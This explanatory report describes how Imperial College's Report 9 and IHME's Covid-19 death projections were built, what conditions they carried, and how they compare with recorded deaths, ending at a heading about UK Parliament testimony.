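# Epidemic Model Projections Presented to Legislators in Early 2020

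## Background: two sets of death projections and the terms used for them

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through Britain and the United States, university research groups at Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle published estimates of how many people the disease would kill. Within weeks their figures had reached ministers, the UK Parliament, the White House and the US Congress. Governments had little data about the virus and very little time to decide whether to close schools and keep people at home. Most of the figures were conditional, meaning they held only if governments and the public acted in a certain way. Many people nevertheless repeated them as plain predictions and later judged them against the officially recorded death toll.

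### The two groups and the people they advised

Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist, led the Imperial team. In *Report 9*, published on 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) compared what might happen in Great Britain and the United States under various "non-pharmaceutical interventions", meaning measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as isolating the sick or closing schools. They adapted a simulation program they had built for influenza planning and later published as CovidSim. The British government put the paper on its website the same day, on a page titled *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), with a warning that it had not been peer reviewed.

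The government was already familiar with the work. In an emergency it takes scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which during the pandemic had a subgroup of modellers, the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational sub-group (SPI-M-O). According to SPI-M's terms of reference (SPI-M, 2026), the subgroup reported only through SAGE. A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that SPI-M-O's secretariat drafted papers summarising the academic groups' results, and that each contributing group then approved the papers. SAGE drew on these papers for the advice that ministers used. SAGE also formally considered Imperial's own reports.

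The level of agreement among modellers behind a projection depended on when it was produced. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an independent report published by the UK government (updated January 2023), describes how the work began with a handful of models and individual estimates. SPI-M-O started combining models by a statistical method only in about May 2020; before that, its members agreed a position informally. Report 9 was an early projection from one team, although SAGE also heard from others. Parliament was not part of this process and heard from modellers and advisers mostly through its select committees.

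IHME is an independent research organisation within the University of Washington's School of Medicine, directed by Christopher Murray. According to IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), the medical school, other hospital systems and state governments had asked when Covid-19 would overwhelm their capacity to treat patients. Hospital managers needed a number of beds and a date, so IHME published one expected path for each state, assuming that people would keep strictly to social distancing. The Imperial team, whose readers were choosing among policies, compared several paths.

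In Washington, the White House coronavirus task force received the figures. Its coordinator, Deborah Birx, said government scientists had reviewed a dozen models, and she mentioned the University of Washington's in particular, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Interactive COVID Forecast Models Deaths, Medical Aid*. Members of Congress heard from task force officials and could look up IHME's numbers for their own states.

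Between 1 March and 10 June 2020 the main events ran as follows.

- 11 March: The World Health Organization (WHO) calls the outbreak a pandemic.
- 14 March: Last day of the death counts to which the Imperial team calibrates its model.
- 16 March: Report 9 appears, and the UK announces restrictions short of a stay-at-home order.
- 20 March: SPI-M-O gives SAGE its *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19), 20 March 2020*.
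- 23 March: The UK goes into lockdown.
- 25 March: Ferguson gives evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee.
- 25 March: A SPI-M-O working group sets out worst-case and optimistic scenarios in its *Consensus view on COVID-19, 25 March 2020*.
- 26 March: IHME releases its first US total, about 81,000 deaths.
- 31 March: White House officials present a range of 100,000 to 240,000 US deaths.
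- 5 April: IHME (2020) lowers its estimates of the hospital beds and ventilators needed.
- 7 April: IHME's US total stands at 82,000, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *UW model offers hope for Washington's coronavirus response*.
- 4 May: IHME changes its method, and its US total nearly doubles.
- 20 May: IHME puts the US total through August at 143,357.
- 10 June: Ferguson appears before the Commons committee again.
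- 10 June: SPI-M-O completes its *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 10 June 2020*, which SAGE considers the next day.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects to happen, allowing for what governments and the public are likely to do. A statistician makes a forecast if she says in April that about 70,000 people will die by August, having allowed for the policies she thinks likely. If 140,000 people died by then, that would show her forecast was poor.

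A *conditional projection* is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held, with no claim that they will. The best-known number in Report 9, about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, is a conditional projection that assumes no controls and no change in people's behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called that case unlikely in the same passage. A *scenario* is a set of assumptions for which a modeller makes a projection, for instance that schools close, the sick stay at home, and the virus spreads at a given rate.

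In an *unmitigated* scenario, there are no control measures and people take no precautions of their own. *Mitigation* slows the epidemic and lowers its peak without stopping its growth, for example by having only the sick, their households and people over 70 limit their contacts. *Suppression* cuts transmission until case numbers fall, then keeps them low. The Imperial team thought this would require distancing by the whole population. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened under a policy that was not adopted, such as a British lockdown on 16 March.

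In British government planning, a *reasonable worst case* is a severe but plausible scenario for officials to prepare against, not a forecast. Hallett, the chair of the public inquiry, found in *Module 2 Report* that in early 2020 all four UK governments knew of one in which the virus infected up to 80% of the population. Actual outcomes can exceed a reasonable worst case. SPI-M-O later stated that infections and hospital admissions in England were above the one drawn up for winter planning, and the Science Media Centre published *expert reaction to SPI-M document* in response.

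The models' projections depend largely on two quantities. The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune and nothing is done to slow the spread. With the Imperial team's central value of 2.4, ten cases lead to 24 more, and those lead to about 58. The *infection fatality ratio* (IFR) is the share of all infected people who die, including those whose infections were never detected. The team estimated an IFR of 0.9% for Great Britain, or nine deaths per thousand infections.

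A *95% interval* is a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time if the model and its assumptions are right. The first US estimate in Murray (2020), *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, was 81,114 deaths, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106. This interval covers uncertainty about the path of deaths with distancing in place, but not the chance that states would drop distancing early, as many did.

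The original documents do not follow this terminology. Ferguson and colleagues introduced their totals for an unmitigated epidemic with "we would predict". IHME called its numbers forecasts, though they depended on an assumption about policy. *Chapter 5* uses "projection" for an extrapolation of current trends over a few weeks and "scenarios" for longer what-if exercises, which it says are "often misunderstood as predictions".

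Besides the loose use of words, there was a real disagreement about whether models can predict. The same chapter states that models "do not and cannot predict what is going to happen", whereas IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States more than doubled* (2020) gives the institute's guiding principle as producing "the best possible predictions given what we know today". The British statement seems too strong. If policy and behaviour hold steady for three weeks, a three-week projection works as a forecast, and anyone can check it against the deaths that follow. The statement is much closer to the truth for projections that run for months, because a government may change course several times in that period.

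### Why waiting does not test a projection that changes policy

Unlike a weather forecast, a death projection can lead its readers to change the outcome. Suppose a modeller projects a very large number of deaths if the government does nothing, and the government reads this and imposes a lockdown. The number of deaths that follows can't confirm or refute the projection, because the projection assumed that the government would do nothing.

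If the condition behind a projection never comes about, the actual death count can't show whether the projection was good or bad. If the Imperial team had projected two million unmitigated deaths in Great Britain, the death count after the lockdown would not have revealed the error. Modellers therefore can't answer critics just by saying that the condition was never met, and the projection has to be tested in other ways. Antibody surveys can show how many people the virus infected, and so whether the assumed IFR was about right. One can also compare recorded deaths with the projection for the scenario closest to the policy the government adopted.

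What a person should expect, all things considered, is a sum over the policies that might be followed:

E[D] = Σ P(policy) × E[D | policy]

Here D is the number of deaths and E[D] its expected value. P(policy) is the chance that the government follows a given policy, and E[D | policy] is the expected number of deaths if it does. The formula multiplies these two for each policy, and Σ means that the results are added up. A scenario table like the one in Report 9 gives only E[D | policy]. Ferguson and colleagues did not give the chance of each policy, apart from describing the unmitigated case as "unlikely".

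The following numbers are invented. A modeller publishes projections for three policies, and an observer estimates how likely the government is to adopt each policy, before and after it reads the projections.

| Policy (invented example) | Deaths if followed | Chance before publication | Chance after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100,000 | 50% | 5% |
| Mild measures | 40,000 | 30% | 25% |
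| Strict measures | 10,000 | 20% | 70% |
| Expected deaths | | 64,000 | 22,000 |

Before publication, the expected total is 50,000 + 12,000 + 2,000, or 64,000 deaths. Afterwards it is 5,000 + 10,000 + 7,000, or 22,000. The total falls by almost two thirds because publication changes what the government is likely to do, even though the modeller's projections stay the same.

Suppose the government takes strict measures and 12,000 people die. The projection to compare with this total is the one for strict measures, which was 2,000 too low. A newspaper that had reported "100,000 will die" may say that the modeller was wrong by a factor of eight, but its report treated inaction as certain, which the modeller never said. The true number of deaths under no action might have been 60,000 or 150,000, and the recorded 12,000 is very little evidence either way.

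Different readers also need different parts of the formula. A minister choosing a policy needs the projected deaths under each option, because she largely determines the chances herself. A hospital manager, who has to live with the minister's choice, needs the sum. Legislators are in between, since they vote on some measures and only hear about others.

IHME's first figure also fits the formula, as the special case in which one policy has a probability of 1. IHME assumed that every state would keep strict distancing until at least the end of May. It nearly doubled its projection on 4 May, mainly because states had begun to lift their orders, according to Emmanuela Gakidou, one of the institute's lead modellers.

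### The deaths that officials recorded

Officials used several definitions of a Covid-19 death. The simplest to apply is death within a fixed time of a positive test. In August 2020 the UK adopted a limit of 28 days for its headline figure, which appears in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus cases in the UK* (2020). Until then England had counted everyone who died at any time after a positive test, whatever the cause. Officials explained the change in *Behind the headlines* (2020), a post on the blog of what is now the UK Health Security Agency. The new limit removed 5,377 deaths from the total, but it also excluded some people whom the virus had killed more than 28 days after a positive test. In the officials' review, 54% of the 4,219 deaths excluded by a 28-day limit had Covid-19 on the death certificate.

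A count of death certificates relies on a doctor's judgement and does not require a test. This made a large difference in the spring of 2020, when many people who died had never been tested. There are two versions of this count. The Scottish Government's *Weekly Deaths* distinguishes deaths in which Covid-19 was the underlying cause from all deaths in which the certificate mentions it. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts certificates with confirmed or presumed Covid-19, as set out in its *Provisional COVID-19 Mortality Surveillance*.

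Excess deaths are deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. Counting them does not require a test or a diagnosis, but the count includes people who died because they avoided hospital or could not get treatment. Report 9's totals, which leave out the effects of overwhelmed health services, do not include such deaths.

For August 2020, the American count comes from the CDC's *Cases in the U.S.* (2020) and the British death-certificate figure from a report in the Jersey Evening Post. The CDC's *COVID Data Tracker*, in a copy from May 2024, gives a later American count. The most recent totals come from a Wikipedia table, *COVID-19 pandemic by country and territory*; its companion article, *COVID-19 pandemic death rates by country*, is dated 22 March 2026. Wikipedia is not an official source, so these totals are best treated as approximate.

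| Country and date | Deaths | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 11 August 2020 | 41,329 | Deaths within 28 days of a positive test | Department of Health and Social Care |
| UK, 11 August 2020 | 46,706 | Earlier method, with no time limit in England | Jersey Evening Post |
| UK, published by August 2020 | 56,800 | Covid-19 mentioned on the death certificate | Jersey Evening Post |
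| US, 4 August 2020 | 156,311 | Running total on the CDC's daily page | CDC |
| US, copy of May 2024 | 1,188,991 | Provisional deaths due to Covid-19 | CDC |
| UK, March 2026 | 232,112 | Compiled total, mixed definitions possible | *COVID-19 pandemic by country and territory* |
| US, March 2026 | 1,235,885 | Compiled total, mixed definitions possible | *COVID-19 pandemic by country and territory* |

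The totals now grow slowly. England and Wales registered around 600 deaths involving Covid-19 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 7,700 in the first quarter of 2023, according to Health & Protection's *Mortality rates in England and Wales plummet to record lows*.

In August 2020 the choice of definition alone changed the British death total by more than 15,000, so a projection could look much better or worse depending on which count a critic chose. The place and period a projection covers also matter. Report 9 covers Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland, and its suppression scenarios run for two years. IHME's first total ran only to 4 August 2020, as GeekWire reported at the time. The CDC's count on that day was within IHME's interval, about 6,000 below its upper limit. This is weak evidence for the model, because the interval depended on distancing that had begun to lapse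 in May.

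## How the two models arrived at their death figures

The Imperial team built a simulated population, let a virus spread through it and counted the simulated deaths. IHME fitted a curve to recorded deaths and extended it into the summer. The Imperial team could study an epidemic without controls simply by leaving them out of the simulation, but IHME couldn't, because it had no records of a Covid-19 epidemic that had run its course without controls.

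### A simulated population

For Report 9, the team used an individual-based simulation, a program that keeps a separate record for every person in the country. Ferguson (2023) described the program to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*. It divides a map of Great Britain into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people according to census data. Each person has an age and a household, and most have a school, university or workplace. The team generated the schools from data on class sizes and staffing, and the workplaces from data on workplace size and commuting distance. The households are invented, but their mix of ages and sizes matches the census.

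An infectious person can pass the virus on at home, at school or work, or in the wider community, where the chance of meeting someone depends on how far away they live. The team set the model so that about a third of infections happen in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. The team had no measurements of this split for Covid-19 and took it from influenza and from surveys of whom people meet.

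In the team's model, symptoms start an average of 5.1 days after infection, and people become infectious 12 hours before their symptoms start. Those who never develop symptoms become infectious 4.6 days after infection. On average, people infect others 6.5 days after catching the virus themselves. The team made people with symptoms 50% more infectious than people without. It also drew each person's infectiousness from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape 0.25, so that a few people infect many others and most infect hardly anyone. People who recover can't catch the virus again in the short term.

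The team set the epidemic's timing by introducing infections from early January, doubling every five days, and adjusting their number until the simulated deaths matched those recorded up to 14 March, which in Great Britain totalled 20. Ferguson said the team knew this count was incomplete, and the British epidemic turned out to be well ahead of the simulation. This error changes the timing of the peak but hardly affects total deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic. It matters much more for suppression, which depends on acting early.

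The team estimated R0 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. It used a central value of 2.4 and also tested values from 2.0, at which cases double every 5 days, to 2.6, at which they double every 3.8 days. According to Ferguson, the first reliable British hospital data, from the week of 16 to 23 March, later pointed to an R0 of about 2.8 to 3, which is above the paper's range.

### From infections to hospital beds and deaths

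Ferguson and colleagues used an infection fatality ratio (IFR) that rises steeply with age, from 0.002% for children under ten to 0.15% for people in their forties, 2.2% for people in their sixties and 9.3% for those over 80. The average IFR across the people who would catch the virus in Great Britain is 0.9%.

Of 100,000 average infections in the simulation, about 4,400 lead to a hospital stay, typically starting five days after symptoms begin. Of these patients, 30%, or 1,320, need critical care, and half of those critical care patients, 660, die. An IFR of 0.9% requires 900 deaths, so the team set the death rate for the 3,080 hospital patients who never need critical care to produce the other 240.

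The infection fatality rate determines the number of deaths, while the hospital assumptions mainly affect the number of beds. Two days before publication, the team raised the share of hospital patients needing critical care from 15% to 30%, based on clinical reports from Italy. That change doubled the projected demand for intensive care beds but did not change projected deaths. The projections of intensive care beds proved too high. Ferguson said that closer to 3% of infected people went to hospital in the first British wave, and that patients spent less time in intensive care than the ten days his team had assumed. These errors are a fair criticism of the bed projections, but they don't affect the estimate of 510,000 deaths.

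The IFR was hard to estimate because nobody had counted the mild infections in Wuhan. Ferguson said his team used test results from twelve flights that took foreign citizens home from Wuhan between late January and 8 February. Everyone on board was tested, whether or not they felt ill. From the results, the team estimated that about 1% of Wuhan's population had the virus at the peak. Assuming that an infected person tests positive for 14 days, it then worked out how many people were catching the virus each day. Official counts had picked up only about one infection in 19. The team had put the death rate among detected cases at 18%, and 18% divided by 19 is a little over 0.9%. Its first published estimate for China, on 10 February, was 0.8% to 0.9%. With more data, the team lowered this to 0.7%, then raised it to 0.9% for Britain's older population, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%.

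The estimated infection fatality rate (IFR) of 0.9% has proved fairly accurate. Ferguson cited an antibody survey led from Imperial College that put England's IFR between March and June 2020 at 0.9% without care home deaths and 1.43% with them. An independent group from the United States, France and Britain estimated 1.41%. If anything, 0.9% was too low for a population that includes care homes, which the model did not represent separately until May.

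### Checking the 510,000

The total for an epidemic without controls is close to the product of three numbers: the population, the share of it that catches the virus, and the IFR. Ferguson and colleagues put the share at 81% for both countries. With rounded populations of 65 million and 330 million, this gives:

Great Britain: 65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths

United States: 330,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 2,410,000 deaths

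The British product is about 7% below the published 510,000, and the American product is about 9% above the published 2.2 million. The American product is too high because the 0.9% IFR applies to the British population, and Americans are younger on average. The published American figure corresponds to an IFR of about 0.82%.

The British total corresponds to an IFR of about 0.97%. Rounding accounts for much of the difference from the published 0.9%, since an IFR of 0.949% would also be printed as 0.9% and would give almost 500,000 deaths. The remaining 10,000 or so deaths probably come from the exact size of the simulated population and which age groups caught the virus, but the paper doesn't break the total down.

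The 81% follows mostly from R0. With an R0 of 2.4, an epidemic stops growing once about 58% of people are immune (1 − 1/2.4), because from then on each case infects fewer than one other person. At that moment a great many people are still infectious, though, and they carry the total well past 58%. If everyone mixed evenly with everyone else, the final share z would satisfy

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

which gives 88% for an R0 of 2.4. The simulation gives a lower share, as one would expect when people mostly meet their own household, colleagues and neighbours, among whom the virus runs out of new people sooner.

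Ferguson gave the Inquiry much the same calculation, in which infecting 80% of the population at an IFR of 0.9% to 1% leads to about 500,000 deaths in the UK. He added that every epidemic model the government's advisers used would have put the share infected at about 80% or more for an R0 of 2.5 or higher. The best-known number in the paper therefore depends very little on the detailed simulation, and anyone who accepted the R0, the IFR and the condition could have calculated it by hand to within a few per cent.

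### The condition attached to it

Ferguson and colleagues began the paragraph containing their death totals with the condition "In the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The totals come a few sentences later, qualified only by the word "unmitigated", so anyone who quoted that sentence alone would have left out "unlikely". The 510,000 figure does not appear in the paper's summary.

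Report 9 called this scenario "unlikely" because, as its introduction says, people would very probably change their behaviour even if no government told them to. The simulation left this out because, as Ferguson later put it, nobody had a validated model of how people respond to an epidemic. That omission raises the projected death toll, while leaving out the effects of overwhelmed hospitals lowers it. Ferguson thought the 510,000 figure was probably optimistic because it excluded those hospital effects.

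Ferguson's colleague Steven Riley tried to include both effects in a paper that government advisers considered on 11 and 16 March. He assumed that the IFR would rise four- or fivefold once demand overwhelmed hospitals, and that frightened people would avoid each other, prolonging the epidemic to as long as 18 months. He estimated between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson agreed that both effects were plausible but thought the details hard to defend. Nobody knew in March 2020 how large either effect would be. Deaths could therefore have exceeded 510,000, although people sometimes treat an unmitigated scenario as an upper limit.

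Ferguson said that he and his coauthors published a scenario they thought unlikely because one can't say how many lives a measure saves without estimating what would happen without it. That is right, but it means the unmitigated total is a baseline for the paper's other figures and is of little interest on its own.

### Mitigation: about half the deaths

The team then added control measures to the model, alone and in combination. For each measure, it had to assume how much people's contacts would change and how many people would comply.

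| Measure | Assumed effect on contacts | Assumed compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Case isolation | People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days; their contacts outside the household fall by 75% | 70% |
| Household quarantine | The whole household stays at home for 14 days; contacts in the community fall by 75%, contacts at home double | 50% |
| Distancing by over-70s | Contacts fall by 50% at work and by 75% elsewhere outside the home; contacts at home rise by 25% | 75% |
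| Distancing by everyone | Contacts fall by 25% at work and by 75% elsewhere, except in schools; contacts at home rise by 25% | All households |
| School and university closure | All schools and three quarters of universities close; contacts rise by 50% in the homes of students and by 25% in the community | Not applicable |

These percentages are judgements, and the team called most of them pessimistic. None of them covers a stay-at-home order like the one of 23 March. Ferguson compared the paper's strictest package with the measures the Prime Minister had announced in the week before the lockdown.

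For mitigation, the team assumed that measures would last three months, or four for people over 70. The next table shows the projections for Great Britain, assuming an R0 of 2.4 and measures that begin in a county after 100 intensive care cases.

| Measures in force for three months | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| School and university closure | 501,000 | 156,000 |
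| Case isolation | 421,000 | 122,000 |
| Case isolation and household quarantine | 349,000 | 85,000 |
| The same, with distancing by everyone | 443,000 | 123,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by over-70s | 258,000 | 61,000 |
| The same, with school and university closure | 363,000 | 57,000 |

The best package cuts deaths from 510,000 to 258,000, the reduction by half reported in the paper's summary. Ferguson and colleagues estimate 1.1 to 1.2 million deaths in the United States under the same policy.

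Some stricter packages lead to more deaths. Adding distancing by the whole population to case isolation and household quarantine raises deaths from 349,000 to 443,000. The measures work so well for three months that few people catch the virus and become immune. When they end, the epidemic starts again in a population that is still largely susceptible, including older people. Adding school closures to the best package raises deaths by about 105,000 for the same reason. The extra deaths come from stopping the measures after three months, which a politician who read only this table might not realize.

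Ferguson considered even the figure of 258,000 deaths optimistic. It relies on people over 70 cutting most of their contacts while everyone else carries on, and frail people can't avoid their carers. The projected demand of 61,000 intensive care beds far exceeded the roughly 5,000 that Great Britain could provide in an emergency. This shortage was Ferguson and colleagues' main argument against mitigation, and it did not depend on fine details. Ferguson noted that hospitals would have been overwhelmed even with an IFR of 0.3%.

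### How to read the suppression table

For suppression, the team replaced the three-month limit with a rule for when measures start and stop. Case isolation and household quarantine, if included, start in late March and stay in place. Distancing by everyone and the closure of schools and universities start when the weekly number of new Covid-19 patients diagnosed in intensive care nationwide exceeds a set trigger. With a lower trigger, the government reacts earlier. These measures stop when the weekly number drops to a quarter of the trigger and restart if it rises above the trigger again.

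Report 9 has 20 rows of such results, for four values of R0 and five triggers. Six are below. The last column is the share of time that distancing is in force when the government uses all four measures.

| R0 | Trigger (intensive care cases per week) | No action | Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing by everyone | School closure, case isolation, distancing by everyone | All four measures | Time in force |
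|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 60 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 6,400 | 5,600 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 400 | 410,000 | 44,000 | 30,000 | 26,000 | 55% |
| 2.4 | 60 | 510,000 | 85,000 | 12,000 | 8,700 | 78% |
| 2.4 | 400 | 510,000 | 98,000 | 53,000 | 39,000 | 71% |
| 2.6 | 60 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 | 85% |
| 2.6 | 400 | 550,000 | 120,000 | 71,000 | 48,000 | 76% |

The bottom row of Report 9's table assumes that the virus spreads at the fastest rate the team considered and that the government waits for 400 intensive care cases in a week before acting. In that row, 550,000 people die in Britain with no action and 48,000 with all four measures. The lowest total in the table is 5,600, for the slowest spread, the earliest trigger and all four measures. Quoting either 5,600 or 550,000 as Report 9's British death toll is accurate only if the assumptions behind the figure are included.

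With an R0 of 2.4 and all four measures, acting earlier by lowering the trigger from 400 to 60 cuts projected deaths from 39,000 to 8,700. Distancing is in force for only slightly more of the time, 78% instead of 71%. A government with a high trigger can wait a few weeks at the start, but it then holds the epidemic at a higher level for as long as the policy lasts.

These totals cover two years, so comparing them with deaths in the first wave alone is misleading. The British count of about 41,000 in August 2020 falls between the 39,000 and 48,000 in the column for all four measures only by coincidence, because most of the two years still lay ahead. Most people would still have been susceptible at the end of the two years, and Ferguson and colleagues warned that restrictions might be needed until a vaccine was available, perhaps for 18 months or more.

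No row in the table describes what Britain did. By 22 March, the day before the lockdown, intensive care units had already admitted more than 400 Covid-19 patients in a week, so Britain had passed the table's highest trigger before it took its strictest measures. R0 was probably above 2.6 as well. The suppression scenarios, which were the closest to Britain's actual policy, underestimated deaths in the first wave, despite the paper's reputation for exaggeration. Ferguson acknowledged the underestimate and attributed it to the late start.

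For lack of data, the team also assumed in its simulation that children catch the virus as easily as adults. Children under 14 caught the early 2020 variant less easily, so the table probably overstates how much closing schools, especially primary schools, could help.

### The curve behind IHME's forecasts

IHME's first model fitted a curve to the deaths recorded so far and used the rest of the curve to project future deaths. It did not simulate people, households or infections. IHME later explained that it worked from deaths because daily deaths are a better guide to the need for hospital beds than case counts, which depended on how much each state was testing.

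The formula is in *Appendix B* (2020), IHME's technical description of its program. On day t, cumulative deaths per head of population in a given place are

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve that climbs from −1 to 1. It comes from adding up the area under a bell curve:

erf(x) = (2/√π) × ∫₀ˣ e^(−τ²) dτ

Cumulative deaths start near zero, climb and level off. Three parameters determine the curve. The level, p, is the total at which deaths level off. The inflection point, β, is the day on which daily deaths peak. The slope, α, determines how quickly the total climbs and levels off.

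Daily deaths are the rate at which the cumulative total grows, or the derivative of D:

D′(t) = (pα/√π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

The day t appears only in (t − β)², which has the same value ten days before the peak as ten days after it, so daily deaths are equal on those two days. In a hypothetical state with 1,000 total deaths and an α of 0.1, the curve gives about 56 deaths on the peak day, about 21 a day ten days before and after it, and about one a day 20 days before and after it. Half of the deaths occur before the peak, so once the curve puts a state at its peak, the forecast of the final total is twice the deaths so far.

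IHME chose this curve, the error function, because it fitted the available data better than the logistic, another S-shaped function the team had tried first. There was no epidemiological reason for the choice. Aravkin (2020), one of IHME's modellers, defended curves of this kind as easy to interpret, able to pick out the signal in noisy data, and stable in long-range forecasts. A fixed shape keeps forecasts from swinging wildly when there are only a few days of data, but if the real epidemic has another shape, the forecasts will keep being wrong in the same direction.

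Many American states had recorded only a handful of deaths by late March, too few to estimate the curve's three parameters. IHME therefore fitted all its locations together in a mixed-effects model. The model gives each state its own parameters but pulls them towards the average of all locations, most strongly where there is least data. As a result, the curve for a state near the start of its epidemic was based largely on data from other places.

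### Wuhan and the assumption about distancing

IHME used Wuhan to estimate the time from the start of distancing to the peak in daily deaths. When IHME published its first forecasts on 26 March, Wuhan was the only place where daily deaths had peaked, according to IHME's notes as quoted by National Review. The peak there came 27 days after strict distancing began.

To carry this over to a state, the team measured how quickly the state had acted. It counted the days from when deaths passed 0.31 per million people (about three deaths in a state of ten million) until the state had ordered at least three of four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and severely restricting travel. Under one of the weighting schemes in *Appendix B*, a day with one measure in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four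 as zero. A state that spent four days with one measure and six days with two would score about 4.7. The team combined this score with the delay seen in Wuhan and scaled the result so that Wuhan's value was 1. Depending on the version of the model, a slower state got a later peak or a higher final total, and IHME averaged the versions.

So the model projected an American state's peak using the timetable of a Chinese city whose government had enforced much harsher restrictions than any in the United States. The score recorded which orders a governor had signed but not whether people obeyed them. IHME began to correct for this only on 17 April, when it added data on people's movements from Google and two other companies.

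The forecasts also depended on orders that governors had not yet signed. According to *Appendix B*, they assumed that states would keep all existing measures in force and adopt the missing ones within seven days, a period that changed to 21 days on 17 April.

### The first total and the change of method in May

The first US total, about 81,000 deaths (interval 38,000 to 162,000), covers the four months after Murray and his team submitted their preprint on 25 March. The team expected daily deaths nationwide to fall below ten between 31 May and 6 June, which IHME treated as the end of the wave.

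For hospitals, the important result was a projected shortage of 64,175 beds at the peak in the second week of April, with an uncertainty interval of 7,977 to 251,059. This estimate was far less certain than the death total that became famous. Its upper limit was over 30 times the lower one, compared with about four times for deaths.

Problems with the curve appeared within weeks. Aravkin said that some places had wider peaks than the bell curve allows, and that in others deaths fell more slowly than they had risen. During April the team responded by adding 13 copies of a location's bell curve, with peaks two days apart and each with its own weight between 0 and 1. The sum can be lopsided or have a flat top, so it follows the recorded deaths more closely, but it still has to fall to zero eventually. No combination of these curves can produce a second wave months later, and a Johns Hopkins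 review of the preprint listed resurgences and slow declines among the things the method couldn't capture. In the Imperial simulation, by contrast, infections rise again whenever measures end too soon.

On 4 May IHME combined its curve with a disease transmission model, which follows the spread of infection through a population and can therefore represent the effect of people meeting more often. IHME said in its press release (IHME, 2020) that the new version accounted for changes in distancing orders, movement, testing and contact tracing, and could predict a resurgence. The projected US death total to early August rose to 134,475, with an interval of 95,092 to 242,890. This projection allowed for the 31 states that IHME expected to have eased restrictions by 11 May.

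Gakidou named the lifting of distancing as the main reason for the increase, but IHME's release notes, as reprinted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington’s Institute for Health Modeling* (2020), attribute it to both updates to the model of deaths and the new treatment of movement and distancing. IHME also noted that peaks in several countries were flatter and longer than it had expected. Such places had peaked with distancing in force, so lifting it can't explain why the curve fitted them badly. Some of the shortfall in the first total must therefore come from the shape of the curve, though the published figures don't show how much.

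### Two kinds of range

Both groups published low and high numbers, and these look alike on the page. They came about in quite different ways.

| | Imperial, Report 9 | IHME, first release |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | R0, the set of measures, the trigger | The height, timing and steepness of each state's curve |
| What stayed fixed | The IFR, people's compliance, no precautions beyond the measures | The shape of the curve, strict distancing in every state |
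| What the range is | Results for different scenarios, with no probabilities | A 95% interval within a single scenario |

The figures of 5,600 and 550,000 deaths in Report 9 assume different policies and different values of R0. The table doesn't give a probability that the true number will fall between them, or show that the middle of the range is the most likely result. A government can move from one column to another by changing its policy, but it can't choose R0. Combining the figures into one range hides this difference.

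The paper also leaves out the uncertainty in each cell of the table. Ferguson pointed out that projected deaths rise and fall in proportion to the IFR, and conceded that the team could have said so in the text. His team's interval for the IFR ran from 0.4% to 1.4%. Applying that interval to the 510,000 gives a range of about 230,000 to about 790,000 deaths, with the policy and R0 unchanged. By comparison, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 moves the total only from 410,000 to 550,000. The paper explores R0 at length but keeps the IFR fixed in its tables of deaths, so readers saw the smaller uncertainty. Ferguson's defence was that the IFR did not change the choice between mitigation and suppression. That is a fair answer for a minister making the choice, but it does not help someone judge how far to trust the number.

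IHME's range does come with a probability, but only for one scenario. In the first release, the team calculated the range from how much better one curve fitted the data than similar curves did, and from how much the curves differed between locations. This calculation could not detect an error in the assumed bell shape. From 5 April the team used a better method, which Aravkin described. They fitted the model to part of the data, predicted the deaths they had held back, and used the size of the errors to set the interval. The errors grew with the length of the forecast and shrank as data accumulated. This method can detect a badly fitting curve, but IHME could learn very little from it about the end of distancing, because in April hardly any of the places in its data had lifted their restrictions.

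IHME's April preprint, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), states that planners need the most likely path but will want to prepare for the higher values. By that reasoning, a hospital manager using the first release should have prepared for closer to 162,000 deaths than 81,000.

American readers could not compare the two models' death totals for the same policy. The Imperial team gave US totals for no action (2.2 million) and mitigation (1.1 to 1.2 million), but for suppression it said only that the US results were similar in kind to the British ones. IHME gave a total only for strict distancing. The 2.2 million is more than 13 times the upper limit of IHME's interval, but both projections could have been correct, because Imperial's figure assumed that no one would act to slow the epidemic, while IHME's assumed that every state would adopt nearly all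 the distancing measures.

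## What the UK Parliament was told

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Neil Ferguson each told a House of Commons committee in March 2020 that Britain might keep Covid-19 deaths to about 20,000. By June the official count was above 40,000, and members of both Houses wanted to know why. Readers can use the numbered questions in the committee transcripts to check which conditions the witnesses attached to the figure and which ones members later omitted.

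### 17 March: the 20,000 as a hope

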